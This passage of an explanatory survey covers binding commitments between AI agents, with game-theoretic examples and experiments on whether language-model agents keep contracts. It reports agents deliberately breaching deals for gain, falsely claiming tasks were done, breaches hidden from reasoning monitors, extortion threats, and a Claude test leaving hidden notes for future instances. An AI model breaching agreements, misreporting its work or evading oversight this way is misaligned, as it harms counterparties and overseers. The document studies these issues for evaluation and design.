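# Binding Commitments Between AI Agents: Trust, Threats, Rigidity and Accountability

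## What it means for one AI agent to bind itself to another

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents now buy services, exchange information and hand work to one another for their principals. When two agents make a deal, each principal needs some reason to think the other's agent will do its part. Between people, that reason may be a signature, a deposit or a long acquaintance. Researchers who study binding commitments between AI agents ask what can replace these when the parties are software, and what harm the replacements can do.

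*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action, so that going back on it becomes impossible or would leave the actor significantly worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through. An agent can be bound without reassuring anyone, for example if it would lose a deposit that nobody else can see. A good bluff can also convince others that an agent is bound when it is not.

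A commitment device is whatever binds an agent to a commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates soft devices, which change the incentives for an action (a penalty for late delivery), from hard ones, which remove the action, as when an invading general burns the boats so that the army can't retreat. One party can set up a unilateral device alone, while a multilateral device, such as a legal contract, takes effect only when several parties consent. Commitments may also be unconditional ("I will deliver on Friday") or conditional ("I will deliver on Friday if you have paid").

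A promise by itself is only a statement about future conduct. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that instructions, policies and the terms of a deal are all text, and that text cannot make an agent comply. The agent may make a mistake, follow a malicious instruction hidden in an email, or favour the company that built it.

An AI agent can make a promise it has no means of keeping. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that say "I will remind you tomorrow" although their software will not run again until the user writes. Four small models with freely downloadable weights, given no tools and no description of their own set-up, made empty promises or falsely claimed to have already done the task in 45.9% of responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%.

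Better models shrink that problem, but being able to keep a promise does not bind an agent to it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play six repeated games in which they announced each move before choosing it, with no penalty for departing from the announcement. In groups that mixed models, some agents treated the announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

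### A job worth 100 that nobody does

Suppose a buyer's agent wants a customer database cleaned up, a job worth 100 to its principal. A supplier's agent can do it at a cost of 60, and the two agree on a price of 80. If both keep the deal, the buyer and the supplier each gain 20, for a joint gain of 40.

One agent has to go first, though. If the buyer pays in advance, the supplier earns 20 by delivering but keeps the whole 80 by defaulting. If the buyer pays on completion, the supplier has already spent its 60, and the buyer ends up with 100 instead of 20 by withholding payment. Each agent can work this out about the other, so neither moves first, and they forgo a joint gain of 40 even though both principals wanted the trade.

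Going first takes a lot of trust in a stranger. A buyer that pays first stands to gain 20 or lose 80, so paying makes sense only if it thinks the chance of delivery is above 80%. A supplier that works first stands to gain 20 or lose 60, so it must think the chance of payment is above 75%. This problem is common, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) explains that the incentive to defect arises because the costs of cooperating often come early and the benefits late. In this literature, to defect means to break an agreement, or to take one's own gain when joint restraint would leave both sides better off.

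If both agents act at the same moment, without seeing each other's move, the deal becomes a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game-theory model of two parties who fail to cooperate even though both would gain from it. Each cell lists the buyer's result first.

| | Supplier delivers | Supplier does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 20, 20 | −80, 80 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 100, −60 | 0, 0 |

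The buyer does better by not paying, whether or not the supplier delivers. It gets 100 rather than 20 if the supplier delivers, and 0 rather than −80 if the supplier does not. The supplier likewise does better by not delivering. It gets 80 rather than 20 if the buyer pays, and 0 rather than −60 if the buyer does not. So the supplier does not deliver, the buyer does not pay, and both get 0.

The players already know everything relevant, so better understanding and more talk would not help, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* observes of the game in general. A conditional commitment would help. If the supplier can bind itself to deliver if and only if the buyer pays, the buyer gets 20 by paying and 0 by not paying, so it pays. An unconditional commitment to deliver would fail, because the buyer could then keep its money and still get the 100.

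The binding need not be absolute either. A supplier that has already been paid gains 60 by defaulting (80 rather than 20), so any device that makes it lose more than 60 if it defaults removes the temptation. A buyer that pays last gains 80 by defaulting, so it must stand to lose more than 80.

The hold-up problem is closely related to this dilemma. It arises when one party must spend money or reveal something before the other is committed. Suppose the supplier has already spent 60 building the database, and no one else has any use for it. The buyer's agent can now offer 10 instead of 80, and the supplier is better off accepting than getting nothing. A supplier that expects this will not start work.

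Hold-up is worst when the thing for sale is an idea, because a buyer must see an idea to judge it and cannot give it back afterwards. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who could realise only a fraction of an idea's value alone. The buyer can take any part the inventor discloses without paying for it, so the inventor discloses nothing. If the idea is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 50 without it, the other 50 is never created.

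### Why agents start with little trust

People face these problems too, but they mostly cope because they have courts, reputations and some sense of whom they are dealing with. AI agents have less of this support. Hammond and colleagues expect them to earn little trust by default, because people can deploy them remotely and create or destroy them easily, and because the agents may be able to deceive others and hide what they are doing.

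A human service contract combines a lasting provider, a skill, a duty to perform, liability and a claim to payment. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) observe in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that these can be separated in software, since an operator can copy an agent's competence without copying its account or contractual history, and an agent can exist for exactly one task. The supplier that takes the 80 may no longer exist when the buyer complains. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) concludes that reputation disciplines an agent poorly if its controller can drop one identity and easily make another.

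An agent's counterparty may also not know what it has made an agreement with. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) stress that developers train these systems by methods that leave their goals opaque, and that operators add instructions which outsiders generally do not see. An operator can change the instructions or the underlying model after the agent signs a deal and before it performs it, and the counterparty may have no way of telling. Ciliberto and colleagues note that legal systems do not generally recognise an agent as a person that must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may remain liable. Assigning legal duties to the agent would not by itself give it a reason to care about them.

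In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that greater intelligence alone will make agents better at convincing each other. Humans share an evolutionary history and strong adaptations for social coordination, but AI systems trained separately by different developers, using different methods, share neither. They may be as unreadable to one another as human brains are, or more so. This is conjecture about future systems, but in the mixed groups in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, present-day models from different companies failed to agree on what an announcement meant.

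### What software can do that people cannot

Unlike a human negotiator, however, a program can run fixed code and let the other side read it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that are fully transparent to one another and can therefore cooperate where classical game theory predicts defection. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) instead analyses agents that can give up some of their payoff to run a copy of their counterpart beforehand and learn what it will do.

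It is unclear how far this carries over to agents built on language models. Billions of learned parameters are much harder to check than a few lines of code that release a payment on delivery, and Hammond and colleagues found no practical applications of mutual code-reading as of early 2025. Reading an agent's code also doesn't establish that the agent runs it. In an example from a research agenda by the Effective Altruism Foundation, two robots each press a button, and someone still has to verify that the program on display is what moves each robot's finger.

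Software can also forget, which people cannot do on request. This offers a way out of hold-up over ideas. In the scheme of Stephenson and colleagues, both sides send agents into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents secret from outsiders. The steps are these:

1. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the idea.
2. Inside the seal, the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain over a price.
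3. If both accept, the idea goes to the buyer and the money to the inventor at the same time.
4. If either declines, the environment deletes the whole session.

Suppose the idea is worth 100 to the inventor and buyer together, and 50 to the inventor alone. If they split the extra 50 evenly, the inventor gets 75 and the buyer gets 25. Without the sealed environment, the inventor would have got 50 and the buyer would have got 0.

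In the model, the hardware can fail. Splitting the secret among several providers protects only ideas worth up to a certain amount. That limit depends on how many providers would have to collude, how likely they are to be caught and the penalty they would then pay.

The environment also has to enforce deletion, because the agent's word is not enough. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that a computational agent could keep hidden copies unless technology prevents it. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, anticipating that its memory would be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

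### Too little commitment, and too much

The ability to make binding commitments can help AI agents trust each other, but it can also cause harm, so Hammond and colleagues call it "dual-use." They name three kinds of failure: inefficient outcomes, threats and extortion, and rigid or mistaken commitments.

A lack of trust leads to inefficiency. The forgone 40 is a small example, and the large ones involve states. Hammond and colleagues mention one hypothesis about the First World War, that Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia had no way to bind itself not to expand. Leskelä adds that even when no fighting follows, parties that cannot make enforceable commitments keep spending on arms and other preparations against one another.

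The same devices that remove the inefficiency also make threats and extortion possible. Suppose the supplier's agent holds the customer records and threatens to delete them unless the buyer pays an extra 50. Deleting them would leave the supplier worse off, so it has no reason to go ahead once the buyer has refused. In a single encounter, a rational buyer therefore ignores the demand. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda sets out this reasoning and notes that the threat becomes credible if the threatener has visibly removed its own option of backing down, for instance by handing the deletion to a program that nobody can stop.

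The promise "I deliver if you pay" and the threat "I delete unless you pay" are both conditional commitments. A device that can enforce the promise can also enforce the threat, and so could be used for ransomware, unless someone restricts what agents may use it for.

A commitment has to be rigid to work, which is a drawback when circumstances change. Suppose the cost of cleaning the database jumps from 60 to 130 after the supplier has irrevocably bound itself. The job is still worth only 100, so performing it now destroys 30 of value, and no one can call it off. A mistaken reading of events can also trigger a commitment as surely as a correct one. Hammond and colleagues use the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated, to show how little chance an automatic commitment leaves to reconsider. They also point out that some commitments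 are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which creates an awkward incentive to hand them to an AI agent and remove human control.

Another worry is who gains when commitment succeeds. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives an example in its chapter on cooperation. Rita and Robert ask their assistants to book a restaurant for the two of them. Rita likes Japanese food and Robert likes Italian. If Rita's assistant credibly commits to the sushi place, Robert can only go along or bypass the assistant altogether. The most successful assistants, from their users' point of view, will therefore be those that commit "the fastest and the hardest", and the chapter predicts an arms race among competing providers over this ability. Robert may also come to trust Rita less without either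 of them noticing that the software is to blame. The harm is small between friends, but the chapter treats the problem as far more serious if elected representatives divide public money this way.

The database job has the same structure once the price is open to negotiation. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both sides better off. A supplier's agent that binds itself to refuse anything below 95 leaves the buyer a choice between gaining 5 and gaining nothing, and so collects 35 of the 40 available for its principal. Principals can readily produce such agents because, as Hadfield and Koh note, they can in principle choose an agent's preferences quite freely and so make it less eager for a deal than they are.

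Gabriel and colleagues also see benefits in commitment. The same abilities would let assistants make promises that others can verify, and search a far wider range of binding agreements than people can negotiate face to face. Their argument about speed and hardness is also theoretical, not based on measurements of deployed assistants, and it holds only if the counterpart gives way. If the buyer's agent has meanwhile bound itself to pay no more than 65, neither agent can yield, like drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels, and there is no sale.

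## Do AI agents keep agreements that nothing enforces?

If the supplier's agent in the database job would deliver even though nothing enforces the agreement, the buyer can safely pay first and spend nothing on deposits or lawyers. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents behave this way. It runs Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in ContractSim, a simulated supply contract in which the only sanction for a breach is that the other side may stop performing.

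### A catering contract with no court behind it

One agent plays a customer with a budget of $200, and the other plays a caterer who turns mozzarella, basil and tomatoes into pizza, pasta and soup. In the first stage, they have up to 50 rounds to negotiate a contract in ordinary English. The contract must give a price for each dish, the quantities in each delivery and the amount of each payment, and they can add any other terms.

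In the second stage, they carry out a contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in the five even-numbered weeks, so the last event is a payment.

Six versions of the game differ in the sums at stake and in how much the caterer can rely on its own suppliers. In the most predictable versions, prices are fixed and every order arrives in full. In the least predictable, prices change at random, leftover ingredients spoil, and the caterer may receive as little as half of an order it paid for in full. Only the caterer knows these odds.

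Sajja and colleagues also programmed three reference players, which serve both as partners for the models and as a standard to judge them by:

- The **complier** keeps to the contract whatever the other side does, and earns what it can within the terms.
- The **exploiter** takes as much as it can from a partner that always complies. In this game that means doing nothing: an exploiting caterer collects the payments and never buys an ingredient, and an exploiting customer never pays.
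- The **conditional complier** keeps to the contract until the other side breaks it, and then stops for good.

In games among the reference players, the threat to stop complying greatly reduced the gain from exploitation. An exploiting caterer made an average profit of about $145 when the customer paid regardless, while a compliant caterer made $50. When the customer was a conditional complier, the exploiting caterer made $56 and the compliant one made $49. An exploiting customer did much worse than an honest customer when the caterer was a conditional complier, because the caterer stopped delivering food.

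### The deals they struck

Each model negotiated with each of the three, in both roles, three times in every version of the game. Of these 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. Sajja and colleagues then valued each contract by what the two sides could expect if both then played the conditional complier, so that later bad conduct would not lower the contract's value.

By that measure, 15.1% of the deals left a party worse off than no deal at all. These deals were concentrated in the versions where the caterer faced the most uncertainty. In the four less uncertain versions, all nine pairings of models reached contracts that on average benefited both sides. Seven pairings did so in one of the two highly uncertain versions, and only three did in the other, where the food was worth less to the customer and the caterer started with less money.

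Even there, a simple bargaining program that opens with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline approaches found better contracts, which benefited both sides without either disclosing its private information. Depending on the model, models acting as customers passed over a better earlier offer in up to 27.8% of the negotiations that ended in a deal, and those acting as caterers did so in 13.7% to 31.5%.

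Some contracts were also hard to keep. In 22.6% of all contracts, even a caterer playing as well as the reference player had less than a 95% chance of meeting every term. None of the agreements specified what should happen if, for example, half the tomatoes failed to arrive.

### Who broke the contract, and when

For the second stage, Sajja and colleagues replaced the negotiated contracts with 180 newly generated ones that both sides could expect to gain from, because an agent that has signed a losing contract has an obvious reason to break it. The models played both roles against all three reference players.

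The table shows results against the conditional complier, a partner that never breaks the contract first unless it can't avoid it. A breach is one-sided if it comes before the partner has broken the contract. The last column excludes an agent's gains from breaking the contract. A customer's payoff includes the unspent part of its $200.

| Agent | Games with a one-sided breach | Average payoff | Payoff without gains from breach |
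|---|---|---|---|
| **As customer** | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | $347.1 | $338.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | $355.8 | $342.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | $366.1 | $335.9 |
| Conditional complier | 0.0% | $343.8 | $343.8 |
| **As caterer** | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.9 | $41.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.7 | $39.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.7 | $44.9 |
| Conditional complier | 2.8% | $49.0 | $49.0 |

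The models mostly earned more than the reference player, but without their gains from breaking contracts, all of them would have earned less. Their reliability ranking also changed with their role. Claude Opus 5 was the most reliable of the three models as a customer and the least reliable as a caterer.

GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment. It broke nine out of ten contracts this way, but it paid what it owed in 83% of the weeks before any breach by the caterer. The weekly rate looks respectable because a customer that makes five payments out of six would have almost exactly the same rate.

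The last payment is vulnerable because a conditional complier can retaliate only by stopping deliveries, and after the final delivery it has none left to withhold. A customer that never pays soon stops getting food, but one that cheats only at the end gets all the food at a discount. GPT-5.6 Sol finished about $22 per game ahead of the reference player.

Caterers face a similar temptation if they are paid too early. One of the 180 contracts calls for two pizzas, two pastas and two soups in every delivery, and for payments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. When the fifth delivery is due, the caterer has only $6 left to collect. Unless it has ingredients left over, it must spend at least $16 on them, so it does better to deliver nothing. Claude Opus 5 reasoned this way in one game. It delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then chose to breach the contract.

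The breach rates therefore reflect the payment schedules as well as the agents. Holding back more money until the end would give the caterer a reason to finish but also give the customer more to gain by not paying, so changing the schedule would shift the temptation to breach without removing it.

The models were better at protecting themselves. Customers paired with an exploiter stopped paying at some point in 89.5% to 100% of the games where the caterer had broken the contract first. But some caterers were slow to react to a customer that never paid. Claude Opus 5 lost an average of $19.6 on ingredients and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost $11.4, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing because it bought no ingredients.

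### Incapacity or choice

Sajja and colleagues tested whether caterers broke contracts because they couldn't fulfill them, by varying how hard the contracts were to perform. In the easiest group, a caterer playing well had about a 95% chance of meeting every term, and in the hardest about 55%. The models broke the contract about as often in both groups. Adding clauses that forgave or postponed a shortfall did not reduce breaches either.

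These results pool the three models and both roles, which hides a difference. Sajja and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, use each agent's written reasoning to classify its first one-sided breach as deliberate, a failure of planning or a misreading of the terms. Averaged over the models, 93.6% of the customers' breaches were deliberate and none was a failure of planning, which is plausible because a customer only has to pay.

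On average, 55.6% of breaches by caterers were deliberate, but the share varied widely by model. It was 89.3% for Claude Opus 5, 50.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 27.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. About two-thirds of Gemini's breaches were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients or cash, and its deliberate breaches as a caterer amounted to only about 4% of its games. A deposit might deter a Claude caterer from breaching, but it would do much less to prevent breaches by a Gemini caterer that meant to deliver and ran out of ingredients.

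These labels are preliminary. One model assigned them in a single pass, and 63 of the 162 breaches GPT-5.6 Sol committed as a customer had no usable reasoning to classify. Written reasoning may also differ from what produced the decision.

### What a sentence in the prompt can change

Sajja and colleagues had told the agents to prioritize their own payoff and had not mentioned honesty. An agent could take that as permission to break a contract whenever doing so would raise its payoff, so the researchers reran the games with an extra instruction. In one version, they asked the agent not to violate the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that it would not have to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it committed a violation.

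Either sentence greatly reduced breach rates, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. A general reminder to plan ahead under uncertainty made no significant difference, which again suggests that most breaches were not accidents.

Agents earned less when they behaved better. With both instructions in place, customers' payoffs fell towards the reference player's level, so they lost mainly what they had gained by breaking agreements. Caterers ended up well below that level. A likely reason is that they now tried to complete every delivery but managed their stock less skilfully than the reference player.

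A principal can add the sentence to its own agent's prompt, but it usually can't see the other agent's prompt, and that agent's principal has a financial reason to leave the sentence out. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable compliance will probably need real institutional incentives.

Repeated dealing is one such incentive, and they work out when it is strong enough. Let R be what a party earns from one deal if both comply, T what it earns by breaking the deal while the other complies, and P what it earns if both break it. Assume that everyone detects every breach, and that one breach ends cooperation for good. Complying then pays if the party values the next deal, relative to the present one, at no less than

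(T − R) / (T − P).

In the database job, R is 20 and P is 0 for both sides. T is 80 for a supplier that takes the money without doing the work, and 100 for a buyer that takes the work without paying. The thresholds are therefore 60/80, or 0.75, for the supplier and 80/100, or 0.8, for the buyer. Both will comply if, after each job, they expect at least an 80% chance of another like it. An agent whose principal wants only one job has no such reason to comply.

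Even in a one-off deal, an agent can benefit from being honest if the other side knows its plan before signing, because nobody would sign with an agent they knew would cheat. Sajja and colleagues prove this for an agent that can stick to the plan it adopts, but they point out that the argument fails for small breaches. Suppose the buyer pays for the database in five instalments of 16, and the supplier knows that the buyer will skip the last. The supplier signs anyway, because it will still receive 64 for work that costs it 60.

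### How far the results carry

An agent's breach rate in one trade is a poor estimate of its rate in another, even when the incentives are identical. Sajja and colleagues retold one highly uncertain version of the catering game as a hotel-cleaning contract and as a contract for AI computing services, multiplying the sums of money by 100 and 1,000 but changing nothing else. Averaged over both roles and all three partners, Claude Opus 5 committed a one-sided breach in 32.0% of the catering games, 43.8% of the hotel games and 56.7% of the computing games. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 58.0% to 70.2%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's stayed between 22.7% and 26.7%.

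ContractSim also leaves out much of what helps ordinary contracts survive. The agents could not talk or renegotiate once the contract had begun, so a caterer short of tomatoes could not explain the problem or offer soup next week instead. Their partners were fixed programs that could not complain about a breach or forgive it. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how often deals would break down. On the other hand, each side could see every payment and delivery, while in much real trade a breach is harder to spot.

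### Promises in simpler games

Other experiments reduce the contract to a single announced move. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games. They told each model which moves it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked it to choose a move. The models departed from their announced move in 56.6% of cases.

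That figure overstates how often the models betrayed anyone. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models never chose to promise anything, and many of the departures hurt nobody. The models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. The lower figure is closer to what a trading partner needs to know.

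In the repeated-game experiment *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the models make their own announcements. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, kept every announcement in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, but broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where everyone suffers unless one player bears a cost.

A game in which five agents split a restaurant bill equally shows why a count of broken promises can mislead. If all five order the cheap dish, each gets a payoff of 3, and if all order the expensive one, each gets 2. A group of five Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98.4% of its announcements, but it did this by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left everyone better off. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they soon learned to announce truthfully that they would order the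 expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at 2 because they were keeping promises to order the expensive dish.

The two experiments seem to differ on whether agents break promises deliberately. In the repeated games with the most broken announcements, agents had already planned over 90% of the breaches privately. In the one-round games, most models usually gave no sign in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The difference may come from the prompts. Agents in the repeated games first had to plan both their move and their announcement, whereas agents in the one-round games only had to give a choice and a brief reason. Someone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning will therefore probably miss some breaches.

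There is little evidence on newer models. Tang and colleagues included GPT-6.1 Sol, a later OpenAI model than the one in ContractSim, but they studied promises to users, not to other agents. The model rarely promised things it could not do, but it sometimes promised a reminder or follow-up that its tools could deliver and then did not call the tool. That lapse would harm a trading partner as much as a deliberate breach would.

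### Testing an agent before relying on its word

These experiments suggest a procedure a principal can use to decide whether a promise is enough to hold its counterpart's agent, or its own, to a deal.

1. **Check that the agent can perform.** Compare each promise with the agent's tools, permissions and running schedule. Tang and colleagues show that this takes only a single reply and a description of the set-up. Then check that the agent actually makes the necessary call.
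2. **Reproduce the real deal.** Use the instructions, sums, vocabulary and payment schedule that the agent will work with. If the other side's instructions are secret, include a run in which its agent has orders to maximise profit.
3. **Test both roles, and play to the end.** A trial that stops before the last payment would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's usual breach.
4. **Vary the partner.** A complier reveals what the agent takes when nothing stops it, a conditional complier whether the threat to stop is enough, and an exploiter how quickly the agent cuts its losses. Add the models it will really meet, because Shi and colleagues found that some combinations leave one side much poorer.
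5. **Count broken contracts as well as broken weeks.** Record when each breach happened and how much the agent gained by it. Run a reference player on the same contracts to see how many breaches are down to bad luck. For caterers in ContractSim it was 2.8%.
6. **Separate deliberate breaches from mistakes.** Penalties and deposits can address the deliberate ones. Mistakes call for easier terms or a more capable agent.
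7. **Compare the result with the break-even point.** A buyer that pays first for the database needs more than an 80% chance of delivery. As a caterer, only Gemini 3.6 Flash avoided a one-sided breach that often, in 83.9% of games, although most breaches affected only part of a contract. Small trials prove little here: even a clean record over 180 games is compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 1.7%.

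## Writing the terms: promised payments, code and plain language

A supplier's agent that would default on an unenforced deal may still deliver if the terms make default expensive. One way to do this is to attach payments to actions. Researchers call the result a formal contract, meaning an agreement that a program can read to work out what each party owes in each situation. The agents can still act as they like, and the contract changes only what each choice earns them.

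Suppose both agents in the database job accept a single term: whoever fails to perform pays the other 90. If both fail, the payments cancel. The buyer's result is again listed first.

| | Supplier delivers | Supplier does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 20, 20 | 10, −10 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 10, 30 | 0, 0 |

The buyer now does better by paying, whether the supplier delivers (20 rather than 10) or not (10 rather than 0). The supplier does better by delivering, whether the buyer pays (20 rather than −10) or not (30 rather than 0). Both therefore get 20 with the contract and would get 0 without it, so both have a reason to sign.

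A penalty below the 80 that a buyer saves by defaulting would work as a discount. With a penalty of 70, the supplier would still deliver, but the buyer would pay the penalty instead of the price.

It also matters that the money goes to the other party. A fine paid to the state would deter default just as well, but the buyer would still lose 80 if it paid and the supplier defaulted. Under this contract the buyer gains 10 in that case, so it no longer needs to be 80% sure of delivery before it pays.

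### What a single proposer can achieve

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, turned this device into a general theorem. They start from a Markov game, a model in which several agents act step by step in a shared environment, and their actions determine both their rewards and what happens next. Two extra moves come before play begins:

1. One designated agent proposes a contract. It lists payments between the agents for every situation and combination of actions, and it may include a payment on signing. The payments always sum to zero, so the contract moves reward around without creating any.
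2. Every agent accepts or refuses. A single refusal means that the game goes ahead with no contract.

The theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent would gain by being the only one to change its plan at any point, including points that the plans never reach. This condition rules out threats that an agent would not carry out when the time came. If the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every such equilibrium yields the highest total reward the agents could achieve together.

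The database job shows why. Suppose the supplier proposes the contract. The buyer gets 0 without a contract, so it refuses any contract that would leave it with less, and the supplier can get at most the whole joint gain of 40. It can get all 40 by combining the penalty of 90 with a signing fee of 20 from the buyer. Any contract with a smaller joint gain would leave the supplier with less, so it has no reason to propose one.

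The buyer then gains nothing by signing and could equally refuse. But if it refused, the supplier could give it a reason to accept by lowering the fee to 19.99, or to 19.999. An even smaller cut would always earn the supplier more, so it would have no best offer, and refusal therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium.

In general, the proposer receives

W* − (the sum of what the other agents would get without a contract),

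where W* is the highest possible total. It is selfishness that leads the proposer to maximise the total, because it keeps everything above the others' no-deal payoffs. Christoffersen and colleagues accept that this is unfair in many settings. A designer could cap the payments to protect the weaker side, but the cap might also rule out the contracts that achieve the highest total.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. All agents see the full state of the game, and the contract can identify who deviated. Any agent can pay a penalty as large as the most it could earn in the whole game. Payments happen automatically, so no one in this model can break a contract.

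A contract can require less monitoring if every deviation leaves its own trace, because the contract then needs to compare only the situations before and after each step. For example, a program could check the finished database instead of watching the supplier work, as long as bad work always looked different from good.

The assumption of a single proposer is harder to drop. Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample in which one agent makes proposals first and another takes over later. The first agent can use an early contract to strengthen its position in later bargaining, and the total reward falls short of the maximum.

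They also trained small neural networks, in groups of two, four and eight, to test whether agents would learn by trial and error to use contracts. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, but clearing waste earns nothing. The researchers fixed the form of the contract, a payment for each piece of waste removed, and the agents chose only the amount.

Standard training worked well in simple games but less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned to play under them. The researchers then had the agents practise under random contracts before learning to propose and accept them. In the more complex games, this method nearly always matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the agents' total reward. These experiments are mainly of historical interest now that language models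 can draft their own terms.

### Why binding promises can still waste value

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely over the side effects of their actions should reach an efficient outcome, one that wastes no available gain. Jackson and Wilkie showed in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2002) that the outcome can be inefficient even when everyone knows everything relevant, contracts cost nothing to write and every promise is binding.

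In their model, the players simultaneously announce what each will pay the other for each combination of actions, then play the game. Each announcement binds the player who made it, whether or not anyone accepts it.

One of their examples has two players, here A and B, who can each contribute one unit to something both will use. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3, but contributing a unit costs the contributor 5. The table gives the payoffs under three sets of promises, with A's payoff first.

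| | No promises | Each pays 2 if the other contributes | A pays 1.1 per unit instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both contribute** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| **Only A contributes** | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Only B contributes** | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| **Neither contributes** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither contributes. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by holding back, and both contribute. Coase's reasoning would predict this result.

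But A can do better by promising B 1.1 for every unit that either of them contributes, while B's promise stays as it was. A now does better by not contributing, whatever B does, because contributing would mean paying B an extra 1.1. Knowing this, B contributes, since 0.1 is better than 0. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3. B has the same temptation, so the efficient pair of promises is not stable. In every equilibrium of this game, the players randomise over their offers and some value is wasted.

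Jackson and Wilkie trace the problem to what each player could secure if it alone could make promises. In this game that amount is 3, because a player can pay the other just over 1 to contribute while contributing nothing itself. In a two-player game, a stable outcome must give each player at least this amount. The two amounts add up to 6, but only 4 is available.

Other prisoner's dilemmas pass this test. If each player gets 3 when both contribute and 1 when both refuse, and a lone contributor gets 0 while the other player gets 4, the amount is again 3 each. That is exactly what joint contribution provides, and Jackson and Wilkie show that promises can sustain joint contribution in this case. An agent's principal therefore needs the actual payoffs, not just the general shape of a deal, to tell whether promised payments will work.

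The two results differ because the rules for making contracts differ. If A were the sole proposer under the rules of Christoffersen and colleagues, it could propose a contract in which both contribute and B pays A a signing fee of 2. A would get 4, more than the 2.9 it gets by manipulating the game. Under Jackson and Wilkie's rules, A can offer money but can't demand any, so it has to improve its share by changing how B behaves, even if that lowers the total. Their players can also cancel each other's promises. If A promises to pay B a sum for some action, B can promise to hand it back.

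Jackson and Wilkie suggest two remedies. The parties could sign a joint contract that bars any further contracts between them, so that neither can undo its effect with a later offer. Or they could bring in a third party. Suppose A commits to contributing by promising to pay each of the others a large sum M if it doesn't. If B is the only other party, B can cancel the commitment by promising to return the M. If there is also a third party, B would have to return 2M to cancel it, after receiving only M. The third party needs no stake in the game and takes no action in it.

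In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen later modelled contracts that parties negotiate rather than announce. With two parties, every equilibrium that meets their test of consistency is efficient. With more than two, all free to stay out of the talks, every such equilibrium is inefficient in some situations. There is therefore more reason to expect an efficient outcome from a contract between two agents than from one meant to cover a whole marketplace, provided that both agents sign the contract and it excludes side deals.

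### Contracts that language models write for themselves

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let language models draft payment contracts in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasoned before answering. They told each model to maximise its own points and played the models against one another in every combination. Each agent proposed a contract, all of them voted, and the winning proposal took effect if everyone accepted it.

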